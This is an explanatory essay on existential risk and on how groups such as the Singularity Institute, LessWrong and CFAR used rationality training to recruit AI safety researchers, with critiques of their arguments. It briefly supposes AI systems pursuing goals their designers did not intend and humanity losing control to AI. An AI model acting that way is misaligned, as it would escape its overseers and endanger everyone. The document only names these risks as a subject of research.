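# Existential risk, rationality training and the recruitment of researchers

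## What existential risk is, and which groups teach rationality because of it

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Since the late 2000s, a community worried about this risk, above all from artificial intelligence (AI), has run workshops, summer camps and fellowships on clear thinking, and has looked for researchers among the participants. The best-known provider is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder and president, Anna Salamon, describes its workshops in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). About 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers spend four and a half days together, and the guests take classes in reasoning techniques and try them out on problems from their own lives.

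The founders spent money on rationality training because they wanted to prevent human extinction. They thought that so much was at stake, and that people reason so poorly about dangers nobody has lived through, that better thinking had to come early. An organisation worried about pandemics might pay for vaccine research, and one worried about nuclear war might lobby for treaties, but neither would normally start with a class on making decisions.

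### Existential risk

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A recession in one country is local, and people get through it. Genocide is also local, but its victims do not recover. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can cope with it. An existential risk affects everyone, and humanity cannot recover from it.

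*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives a later and more careful definition, in which an existential risk is one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The definition includes "premature" because humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the universe will eventually be unable to support life, and that extinction at that date would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. "Intelligent life originating on Earth" replaces "the human species" because Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological species is what has value. If our descendants changed so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, that alone would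 not count as a disaster.

An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe by extinction. The definition also covers catastrophes without extinction, and Bostrom's examples include a stable world regime that blocks all further technological change. Such a regime need not kill anyone, and people might live tolerably under it, but it would permanently limit what humanity could achieve. Because the loss must be permanent, a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would fall outside the definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt it. Bostrom thinks they probably would, so anyone who counts such a war as existential, without extinction, has to explain why recovery would fail.

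Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes using "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that any civilisation could reach. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or it might survive but never reach it, which he calls permanent stagnation. Humanity might also reach maturity in a way that is hopelessly flawed from the start, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects.

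Bostrom acknowledges that this scheme involves a value judgement, since whether a development is "desirable", and how serious its loss would be, depends on the standard one applies. For simplicity, he assumes that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it does not matter when a life takes place. He also suggests that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people would not mourn that loss and would not count it as one. People disagree far less about extinction, which has been the subject of most discussion of existential risk.

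Bostrom expects most of the danger to come from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of them ended the species in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record with new technologies, among which he names advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (manufacture at the scale of molecules) and machine intelligence. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes two ways machine intelligence could cause disaster. Humanity could lose control of its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a small group could use such systems to seize power over everyone else and keep it.

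Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgement. He uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the evidence available today. He gives the example of a cave that might contain a hungry lion. A person who cannot tell whether the cave is empty is right to treat it as unsafe. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so an estimate can be no better than the reasoning of the person who makes it.

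### AI alignment and the two kinds of rationality

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If a system helped a terrorist because its makers had built it to obey every user, that would be a failure of safety but arguably not of alignment. The alignment researchers in CFAR's early history were mostly concerned with a harder case, in which a machine far more capable than any person has goals its designers didn't intend.

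This community also uses "rationality" in a particular sense. Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs about the world, and instrumental rationality means acting to reach one's goals, whatever they are. A student who correctly predicts that her thesis will take another two years shows the epistemic kind. If she wants the degree, organises her days accordingly and finishes, she also shows the instrumental kind. A person can have the first without the second, since many people know exactly why they are failing at something and go on failing. Neither kind requires suppressing emotion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's central writer, argues that feelings can be a reasonable response to a situation and can help people act well in it.

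The classes draw on research into cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, and on probability theory, especially the rules for changing a belief in proportion to new evidence. The rationalist community consists of the people who took up these ideas, first on a few blogs and later in shared houses and workplaces, mostly around San Francisco Bay. Its members disagree about who belongs.

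### The organisations and how they are connected

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to speed up the development of AI. He then came to believe that a machine more intelligent than people could endanger them, and by 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it had turned to studying that danger. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In early 2013, after selling its old name, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of the following decade MIRI did mathematical research on how to design a safe AI. In 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and it now calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans.

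Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in November 2005. It was a research centre within the philosophy faculty and the academic counterpart of SIAI. Its staff published on existential risk, the ethics of human enhancement and, increasingly, AI. The university closed it in April 2024 after what the institute described as growing administrative difficulties with the faculty.

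The rationalist community took shape online between these two institutions. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, mostly between 2006 and 2009 and many for the blog Overcoming Bias. In 2009 he created LessWrong, a website where others could discuss the essays and post their own. He also wrote a popular Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero applies the methods of science to magic. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it, so some of the people who later attended workshops on existential risk had started with his fan fiction.

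Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. Salamon recalls that she took up the work at Yudkowsky's suggestion. By her count, about 1,900 guests have attended a CFAR programme lasting four and a half days or longer. The regular workshops stopped in 2020 and resumed in 2025, and over those years the organisation more than once changed how it described its purpose.

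Effective altruism, a movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, developed alongside these groups but had different origins. It took its name in 2011. Many of its members work on poverty, global health or the welfare of farmed animals and have no particular interest in AI. But the movement overlapped closely with these groups from the beginning. The Future of Humanity Institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord, one of the movement's founding philosophers, was on the institute's research staff.

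The movement's main funder began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to GiveWell (2017), the partnership became an independent organisation, Open Philanthropy, in June 2017. In November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) and said its mission would stay the same. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its giving at more than $4 billion across global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community, among other areas. In 2018 it recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2019 and 2020 two grants to MIRI totalling nearly $10 million. These were large sums for organisations of this size, but SIAI, LessWrong and CFAR all began before the money arrived, when the community depended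 on a much smaller circle of donors.

### The size of the field

Salamon joined the effort in 2008 because, she writes, so few people were working on the problem. She recalls "maybe five full-time equivalents", spread across perhaps twenty people. A full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time person, so on her figures the average participant gave about a quarter of a working week. Her figure is a guess, recalled after seventeen years, but the group would still have been small if the true figure was three times as high.

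80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training for the field, reports that by 2025 over a thousand people were working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI, up from a few dozen in 2017. Qureshi's article for 80,000 Hours gives a looser and larger estimate of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. The estimates probably differ more because they define working on the problem differently than because the field grew in the months between them.

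A count by a different method gives a similar order of magnitude. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies called the figure too low, but none supplied its own. Glass.ai also included staff whose work has little to do with extinction, such as those trying to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. All these numbers are imprecise, but they indicate that the field has grown from about five full-time equivalents to a thousand or more.

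The field's small size in its early years explains much about how these groups behaved. In 2008, one more full-time researcher would have enlarged the field by a fifth. An organiser who met a gifted mathematician then had good reason to put days of effort into a single conversation, and a workshop that produced two or three such people a year would have seemed very successful. In a field of a thousand, one more researcher adds only 0.1 per cent, so the case for training has to rest more on what that particular person can do.

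### What rationality training might do for such a group

A class on reasoning could help a group like this in three ways, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Rationality training could make researchers better at their work. When CFAR began, alignment research dealt with machines that nobody had built, so researchers could seldom use experiments to find their mistakes. Errors in reasoning might go unnoticed for years, and a habit of catching them early would be valuable. If the classes had this effect, people who took them should do better research than equally able people who did not. That comparison is difficult to make, because people who choose to spend a long weekend practising reasoning may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

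Training could also lead people to take the risk seriously. Salamon remembers feeling isolated in those years from almost everyone else, for whom the danger of AI "somehow couldn't register". A class that teaches people to follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion might change that, without the teacher arguing for the conclusion. She considers it a strength of the workshops that guests became able, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including their careers. Some later moved to the Bay Area and worked at MIRI, and others helped found the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. These cases don't show why people changed course. They may have weighed the arguments and found them sound, but they had also spent several days living with a dozen likeable people, some of whom already accepted those arguments.

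The remaining use is selection, which would work even if the classes taught nothing. An organiser learns far more about a person from four and a half days of shared meals and exercises than from an interview. Salamon says she used the workshops in this way. She thought the guests most worth her attention and a second invitation were chiefly those who might do good work on AI safety, meaning people skilled in mathematics or computer science who thought in "MIRI-ish ways", and those likely to give money or help organise the community. Between 2012 and 2020, she writes, a large majority of CFAR's donations came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help in some other way.

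Her account comes from a fund-raising appeal for CFAR, which she now intends to run differently, so she had a reason to stress its past faults. But she was often in charge in those years, and the admission does not obviously help her. It also affects how to interpret a programme's results. A list of graduates who became AI safety researchers is evidence that the organisers found suitable people, and perhaps that they persuaded some. It is weak evidence that anyone learned to think better, because a programme that selected people well but taught them nothing useful could produce the same list.

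The three uses can also interfere with one another. An instructor who is looking for recruits gives less attention to everyone else. Salamon says this happened to her, and that she was too tired and too frightened about AI to take much interest in guests with other skills. A guest who knows that the staff are recruiting has a motive to agree with them, which makes it harder to learn to reason independently. Still, the staff weren't tricking unwilling guests. By Salamon's account, many signed up because they hoped to become more rational and so more effective as altruists, and some of the staff wanted them there for much the same reason.

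## The argument on LessWrong that preventing extinction requires better reasoning

The belief that better thinking had to come early predates CFAR. Yudkowsky developed it in the essays that became the Sequences. According to *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, he posted daily on the blog of that name from August 2007 to May 2009, and the blog drew about 250,000 page views a month. He then moved his posts to LessWrong, where they became the new site's first reading material.

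Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom set the case out as a numbered argument, but their writings contain all the steps:

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy so much that even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.
2. Few people work on the problem, so one more capable person makes a noticeable difference.
3. Ordinary human judgement fails on risks of this kind, which helps to explain why so few people work on them.
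4. People can learn to reason better.
5. Teaching them to do so is therefore a way to reduce existential risk.

Someone could accept this conclusion and still think that a donor should pay for research directly, or for a campaign to regulate AI. Yudkowsky tried the direct approach first. He recalls in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009) that it took unusual rationality to see why his institute's work mattered, and that after "years of bogging down" he set about creating rationalists instead.

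### The size of the stakes

Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the war without survivors rules out everything that might happen in that time.

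Bostrom then estimates how many lives would be lost. He supposes that the Earth remains habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He then considers an effort that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or one chance in a hundred million. In expectation, meaning on average over all the ways things could turn out, the effort saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives. It will almost certainly change nothing, but if it does prevent a catastrophe, it saves all 10¹⁶ lives.

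Nearly all of that value comes from people who do not exist yet. About eight billion people are alive today, and one hundred-millionth of eight billion is 80. A reader who gives no weight to future generations should therefore value the same effort at 80 lives.

The 10¹⁶ is Bostrom's most cautious figure. He estimates that there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if humanity spread through space and most future minds ran on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he concludes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs multiply out to 10³⁰, ten billion times more. His conclusion is the same with either figure, which suggests that the argument depends little on getting the numbers right.

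Bostrom derives a rule from this that he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and grants that there are other moral ends. Maxipok sets a goal but doesn't specify whether research, politics or teaching would achieve it.

### Three ways judgement goes wrong

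Yudkowsky (2008) looks to experimental psychology for part of the reason so few people work on preventing extinction when the stakes seem so large. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, he reviews about a dozen findings and applies them to extinction.

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In a study of causes of death, people wrongly rated homicide as more frequent than diabetes or stomach cancer, and a follow-up found that errors of this sort closely matched the coverage in two newspapers. In research on flood plains, residents seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could occur. After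 dams and levees made floods rarer, people took fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage went up. No one has experienced human extinction, so on this account people will tend to underestimate its probability.

Scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow with the size of a problem, may keep people from acting on Bostrom's multiplication. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Scope neglect is only a little weaker when human lives are at risk. When another team raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The usual explanation is that people respond to a mental picture, such as one exhausted bird covered in oil, and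 the picture is the same however many birds there are. Someone who hears that a war might kill a hundred million people rather than ten million does not become ten times more determined to prevent it. Raising the number to 10¹⁶ may add almost nothing to their determination.

The remaining finding comes from a social psychology experiment in which experimenters let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each person looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, and since everyone is trying to look calm, everyone concludes that there isn't one. Yudkowsky says people sometimes ask him why, if some existential risk is real, more people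 aren't doing something about it. He suspects that people hold back partly because they are all asking the same question.

This is a fair warning against treating neglect as proof of safety, but it only justifies discounting the inaction of people who have not examined the danger. If competent people have examined it and dismissed it, their opinion is evidence, and answering them requires an argument about the danger itself.

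Yudkowsky acknowledges that psychologists had not yet studied how people think about extinction specifically, so all these applications extrapolate from studies involving birds, floods and smoke. Other biases in his chapter can make people too worried. Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it cannot make it more probable. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and gave a significantly higher figure. A detailed account of how AI destroys humanity can seem more likely than a vague one for the same reason. Yudkowsky replies that extinction could come about in many ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many things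 will happen. This is a good answer for existential risk as a whole, but a weaker one for any single scenario, including the one that worried him most.

He had made mistakes of this kind himself. He once gave a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, but by 2008 he called this estimate "complete gibberish". He also recalls that when he first thought about future technologies, AI caused him no anxiety because he expected such large benefits from it. As a remedy, he recommends studying the danger itself, because working out how often asteroids hit the Earth requires astronomy, not just the psychology of why people might ignore them.

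### Whether people can learn to do better

Yudkowsky's own survey of the evidence gives limited support to the hope that training helps. In one experiment, people answered numerical questions with ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the right answer. The right answer should have fallen outside their ranges 2 per cent of the time, but it did so 34 per cent of the time. After the experimenters showed them their scores and explained the problem at length, the error rate on new questions fell to 19 per cent. This was a large improvement, but people were still far too sure of themselves, even on a narrow task with prompt and exact feedback.

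Other corrections had little or no effect. Hindsight bias makes events look more predictable once people know that they happened. In a mock negligence case, 57 per cent of people told that a flood had occurred thought the city should have foreseen it, compared with 24 per cent of those not told. When people told of the flood were also explicitly instructed to avoid the bias, 56 per cent still thought so. Paying people for correct answers does little to reduce several other biases, because they are already trying to answer correctly. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody becomes smarter merely because humanity's survival is at stake.

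Knowledge of biases can also do harm. Yudkowsky describes experiments on political opinion in which Taber and Lodge found that students who knew more about politics were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action, since they knew more facts they could use against arguments they disliked. Similarly, a person who has read about overconfidence can accuse every opponent of it, and Yudkowsky says he avoids discussing overconfidence with anyone until he has given this warning. So people can learn to reason better only if they apply what they learn to their own beliefs, and a list of biases gives them no particular reason to do that.

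### How the Sequences drew people in

In *Something to Protect* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a motive that might be strong enough to make people give up flawed methods of reasoning. The title comes from Japanese comics and stories in which characters draw their power from someone they want to protect. He thinks skill in reasoning grows in a similar way. A person who wants to be rational out of pride will defend the methods she already has, because admitting they are wrong would hurt her pride. If something she cares about more depends on the answer, she has a reason to give them up.

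Yudkowsky's example is a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 450 people on average, yet many people prefer the certain option and feel it would be wrong to gamble with lives. He then asks readers to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500, but they do not know which one. The certain option gives her an 80 per cent chance of living, and the gamble gives her 90 per cent. Most parents would take the gamble, and the same reasoning applies to the whole group because everyone in it is somebody's child.

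The essay does not name a cause, and Yudkowsky advises against picking one as a hobby, but he suggests that readers who learn to multiply may recognise a "drastically important cause" when they meet one. A reader who applied that advice to Bostrom's figures would conclude that preventing extinction was such a cause. One of several readers who noticed this, manuelg, wrote that he had an uncomfortable feeling that the posts were a mechanism for attracting people with particular commitments, including libertarians and people who hoped to live for a very long time. When asked where he had "skin in the game", Yudkowsky answered that saying so in the essay would have made it "overt propaganda", and referred the questioner to his website.

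Another reader, Nominull, desperately wanted true beliefs but had no cause, and asked whether he was doomed. Yudkowsky could not tell him how to find one, since his own "just fell into my lap". Existential risk offered such readers a cause, but a poor one for keeping their reasoning in check. A parent learns fairly soon whether a sick child has recovered, but Yudkowsky told a commenter that he did not expect to learn whether he had succeeded for at least another ten years. Salamon later concluded in *Comment reply* that concern about AI did not keep CFAR's training honest.

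Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the teaching programme most clearly in *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), using religion as his test case. He imagines a course in general reasoning that never mentions or hints at religion, and a survey five years later to see whether more of its students have lost their faith than in a control group. The students would learn what counts as evidence, why to prefer simpler explanations, and how to tell a real answer from a phrase that only stops people asking. He thinks a basic undergraduate course could introduce nearly all of it. The same plan would suit AI risk. The teacher would supply the habits of thought and wait for students to reach the conclusion, without arguing for it.

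*Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which followed two weeks later, is about what to do with students who reach other conclusions. Yudkowsky accepts that many of the rationalists he creates will not care about his project. He wants supporters of different causes, from atheism to the legalisation of marijuana, to share the work of spreading rationality and keep quiet about their own priorities while doing so. He also thinks a modest pitch works better. He was once told that an organisation had little luck when it told donors that its work was the best thing they could do, while the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, had great success presenting its work as a cool thing to do. His advice was sincere and generous to other causes, but it also meant that newcomers might spend a long time among people who considered one problem vastly more important than the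 rest before anyone told them so.

Yudkowsky's most popular recruiting tool was probably his fan fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Its plot introduced ideas from probability theory to readers who would never have opened an essay on the subject, and he used the book to ask for donations to CFAR. In the 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through the novel. The survey reached only people who had found the site and stayed, so it cannot show what share of the novel's readers took any further interest. *Read the Sequences*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, credits the novel and the essays with drawing in "lots of people" who now do valuable work in the movement, but gives no numbers.

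### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Readers found a weak point in the argument within days. In the comments under *Something to Protect*, a commenter called Unknown changed the numbers in the choice between saving 400 and 500 lives. In his version, the certain option saves four people, and the gamble has a 0.00000009 per cent chance of saving five billion. The gamble still saves more lives on average, 4.5 compared with 4. Unknown wrote that Yudkowsky had converted him and that he would now take the gamble. Another commenter, Zubon, pointed out that Yudkowsky had made the same choice with his career, since he could have become a firefighter and been nearly certain of preventing several deaths within the year.

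Anyone can exploit people who reason like this. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands money and threatens, without any evidence, to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat, he can always name a number large enough to make paying look right. A commenter called Z. M. Davis illustrated this by joking that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had contacted him and wanted the commenter Unknown to send $100 to the Singularity Institute. Unknown answered that the mugger could have picked any of the people concerned, so the chance of being the one he picks shrinks as their number grows. Davis asked what would follow if the mugger threatened everybody, and nobody in the thread settled the question.

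The usual defence of work on existential risk is that its probabilities are far higher than the mugger's. Bostrom reported typical estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century. But the argument depends on the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe, not on the chance of the catastrophe itself. Suppose that a thousand researchers could together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would then lower it on average by one in 100,000, which is a thousand times Bostrom's illustrative figure and amounts to an expected 80,000 lives saved, even if only people now living count. That probability is low but ordinary, so the mugging objection would not apply. However, this conclusion rests entirely on the one percentage point, which is an assumption.

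The other number in the multiplication can also be disputed. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have inflated the value of reducing the risk, citing Bostrom's calculation as an example. Bostrom's total of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity, once past the present danger, lasts the full billion years. If the risk were instead 20 per cent in this century and every later one, humanity would last about five centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that makes five billion lives. One hundred-millionth of that total is 50 lives, compared with the hundred million Bostrom calculated.

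His defenders can reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity survives the invention of a few hazardous technologies and learns to control them, the risk could fall to almost nothing, and the expected value of preventing extinction would again include a long future. That may be right, but it adds a forecast about the distant future to an argument that already contains several. Someone who thinks this century is very dangerous has to explain why later ones will be far safer.

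People trying to prevent extinction also need to reason well enough to tell whether their work will help or do harm. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, people judging causes of death were right only 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right. No one with that record can tell a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of helping from an equal chance of doing harm. Yudkowsky's own institute is an example, since he founded it to speed up AI development and later decided that AI was the danger.

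### From general reasoning to one conclusion

The plan to teach reasoning and let the conclusion follow assumes that good reasoners will roughly agree. Yudkowsky's own examples give some reason to doubt this. He infers from the religious beliefs of two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, that even the best scientists lack some basic reasoning skills. One could equally infer that great skill in one field is weak evidence of good judgement in another. If so, a gifted rationalist's skill is also weak evidence of good judgement in forecasting AI.

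In LessWrong's 2012 and 2013 surveys, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than hostile AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The question was about mass death rather than extinction, so a reader could have chosen pandemics and still thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. Even so, the answers are evidence against the idea that readers simply adopted the ranking of risks in founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and equally against the hope that training in general reasoning reliably leads people to worry about AI.

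A teacher who is already sure of the conclusion may also take a student's doubts about AI as a sign of poor reasoning and agreement as a sign of progress, in which case her course will seem to work whatever it teaches. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, objected in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's belief in its own superior rationality was poorly grounded. Yudkowsky's imagined experiment would avoid the teacher's problem, because it has a control group and a teacher who is not allowed to hint at the answer. But it would measure only whether students changed their minds, not whether the facts about AI justified the change.

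### The charge that the outlook is an ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres reject the whole framework. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group the rationalist community with effective altruism, transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance human beings), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and three other movements. "TESCREAL" comes from the initials of the seven. Gebru and Torres trace the group to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and argue that its members share a vision of a utopia populated by enhanced or digital people. They say this vision drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly any intellectual task, and that the race harms people alive now, especially those with little power. They see talk of extinction and talk of utopia as parts of the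 same ideology, since both present AI as the most important thing in history.

The texts support parts of this charge. Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives come from counting minds running on computers, and he suggests that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might be an existential catastrophe. Someone who does not value that future has no reason to count the 10⁵² lives. An argument in which one consideration outweighs everything else by many orders of magnitude can also excuse neglecting almost any present harm if people take it literally.

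The history of an idea does not settle whether it is true, however. If an AI system could kill everyone, it would be dangerous whatever the first people to say so believed about human enhancement. Nor does the case depend on a future utopia, because the lives of eight billion people are reason enough to avoid extinction if the probability is more than minute. The label also covers both people trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as they can and MIRI, which wants governments to stop them. Gebru and Torres recommend that engineers stop trying to build general systems and instead build systems with a defined purpose, which they can test. They reject the premises that led Yudkowsky to fear general systems, but following their advice would remove most of what he fears.

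## The Singularity Institute's shared house and visiting fellows, 2009 to 2011

When LessWrong opened in early 2009, it banned discussion of AI until the end of April. One exception that spring was a post by Anna Salamon, who worked for the Singularity Institute, asking whether readers wanted to spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area working on the risks of AI. When someone asked why this was urgent, she said that summer was approaching. She had no fixed programme to offer and was still finding out who might come. Applicants had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. She mostly hoped for older people with real achievements, but would consider promising younger ones.

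Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a large house in Santa Clara. SIAI had also taken summer interns in 2008, but it could now recruit from LessWrong.

Henrik Jonsson, a software developer from Sweden, used his holiday to spend five weeks there. He had worried beforehand that he wouldn't be talented enough. He worked on the website of the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, and on The Uncertain Future, a web tool that lets visitors enter their own probabilities for future events and calculates what follows from them. He also helped with papers by two people at the institute. Some of the projects were finished when he left and others were still going. He also read a great deal, played games and argued about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. He called his housemates the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met.

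### The call for fellows

That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) invited people to come at any time of year. SIAI would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would pay no other stipend. By the summer of 2010, visits lasted from a week to three months.

She asked for people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Many other traits would count in an applicant's favour, including brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, management experience, a legal background, skill at web design, and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader. Fellows could work on decision theory, write academic papers about how quickly AI might improve, make popular videos or tidy up the LessWrong wiki.

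SIAI was asking for experienced people, but its terms suited the young. One reader replied that he would find it hard to take a month off work without a salary. Students, people between jobs and people with savings could accept the offer much more easily than a manager or a lawyer with a family. SIAI had little money, so it may have had no choice.

People applied by sending one email explaining why they were interested and what they could do, with some evidence. Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant person had failed to get in touch for fear of not being good enough, and added: "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She wanted people to apply and let SIAI decide whether to reject them, since glancing at an extra application took little effort and SIAI would lose a great deal by missing a capable applicant.

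This is sound advice about sending an email. Able people do underrate themselves, and an applicant who is turned down has lost only half an hour. But the sentence about timidity makes hesitation a moral failing with the largest possible consequences. A reader who accepted it would find it just as hard to justify turning down an offer or leaving early, and those decisions could affect much more than half an hour of their time. Some readers thought that SIAI itself had caused the timidity. Yudkowsky had written about the programmers who might one day build a safe AI, and had warned that the best on the planet might not be good enough. One reader said this had smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us".

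The site's voting system added some encouragement, as readers gave points to people who commented that they had sent their email. One reader remarked on how many points these comments were earning. Another defended the practice, arguing that people online tend to voice disagreement but not agreement, which gives a false picture of what the group thinks.

One reader asked why SIAI, if it wanted to build a safe AI, recruited from a website of amateurs instead of approaching engineers at Google or Intel. Yudkowsky replied that those companies were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and young stars of other kinds, for a very small group. According to one participant, he had no part in running the fellowship, and its organisers recruited much more widely than he would have. Their invitation for the summer of 2010 did mention a tendency to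 win mathematics competitions. A reader who had taught such students answered that many of them only tackled problems they were confident of solving, a poor habit for research on a question that nobody yet knew how to pose.

An 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills he should develop to become useful to SIAI in a few years. Salamon urged him to email her, because in her experience people chose much better ways of reducing existential risk when they discussed the choice with others. She also gave some general advice for other readers, putting work on rationality first, but told him not to rely on it because she knew nothing yet about his strengths. Her caution was considerate, but it also meant that he would get individual advice on what to do with his life from an organisation that wanted recruits.

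### Life in the house

Mike Blume was a doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, when he joined the first group in 2009. Kaj Sotala, a later fellow who blogged as xuenay, interviewed him in 2010 for *Travel diary, days 38-47*. Blume had found Yudkowsky's essays through links on Reddit. He was still a Christian then, and had stopped thinking about the arguments against his faith because atheism frightened him. The essays on self-deception persuaded him that he already knew the answer. Yudkowsky had predicted that training in reasoning would have this effect. However, the essays were full of references to religion, unlike the course he had imagined.

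Blume acted on AI only after a conversation with Salamon. She organised a meeting of LessWrong readers while passing through Santa Barbara, and the next day the two of them talked about existential risk. As he remembered it, she told him that with billions of lives at stake, even a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. By the time of the interview he had given up the doctorate.

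The multiplication is correct, but the one-in-a-thousand estimate is much harder to defend. If each of the fifteen people in the house had that chance, together they had about a 1.5 per cent chance of deciding whether humanity survived. Salamon may have meant the number only as an illustration, and Blume was recalling it a year later. But Blume left his field partly because of it, and a figure a hundred times smaller would have made that choice look less worthwhile to anyone comparing it with other ways to save lives.

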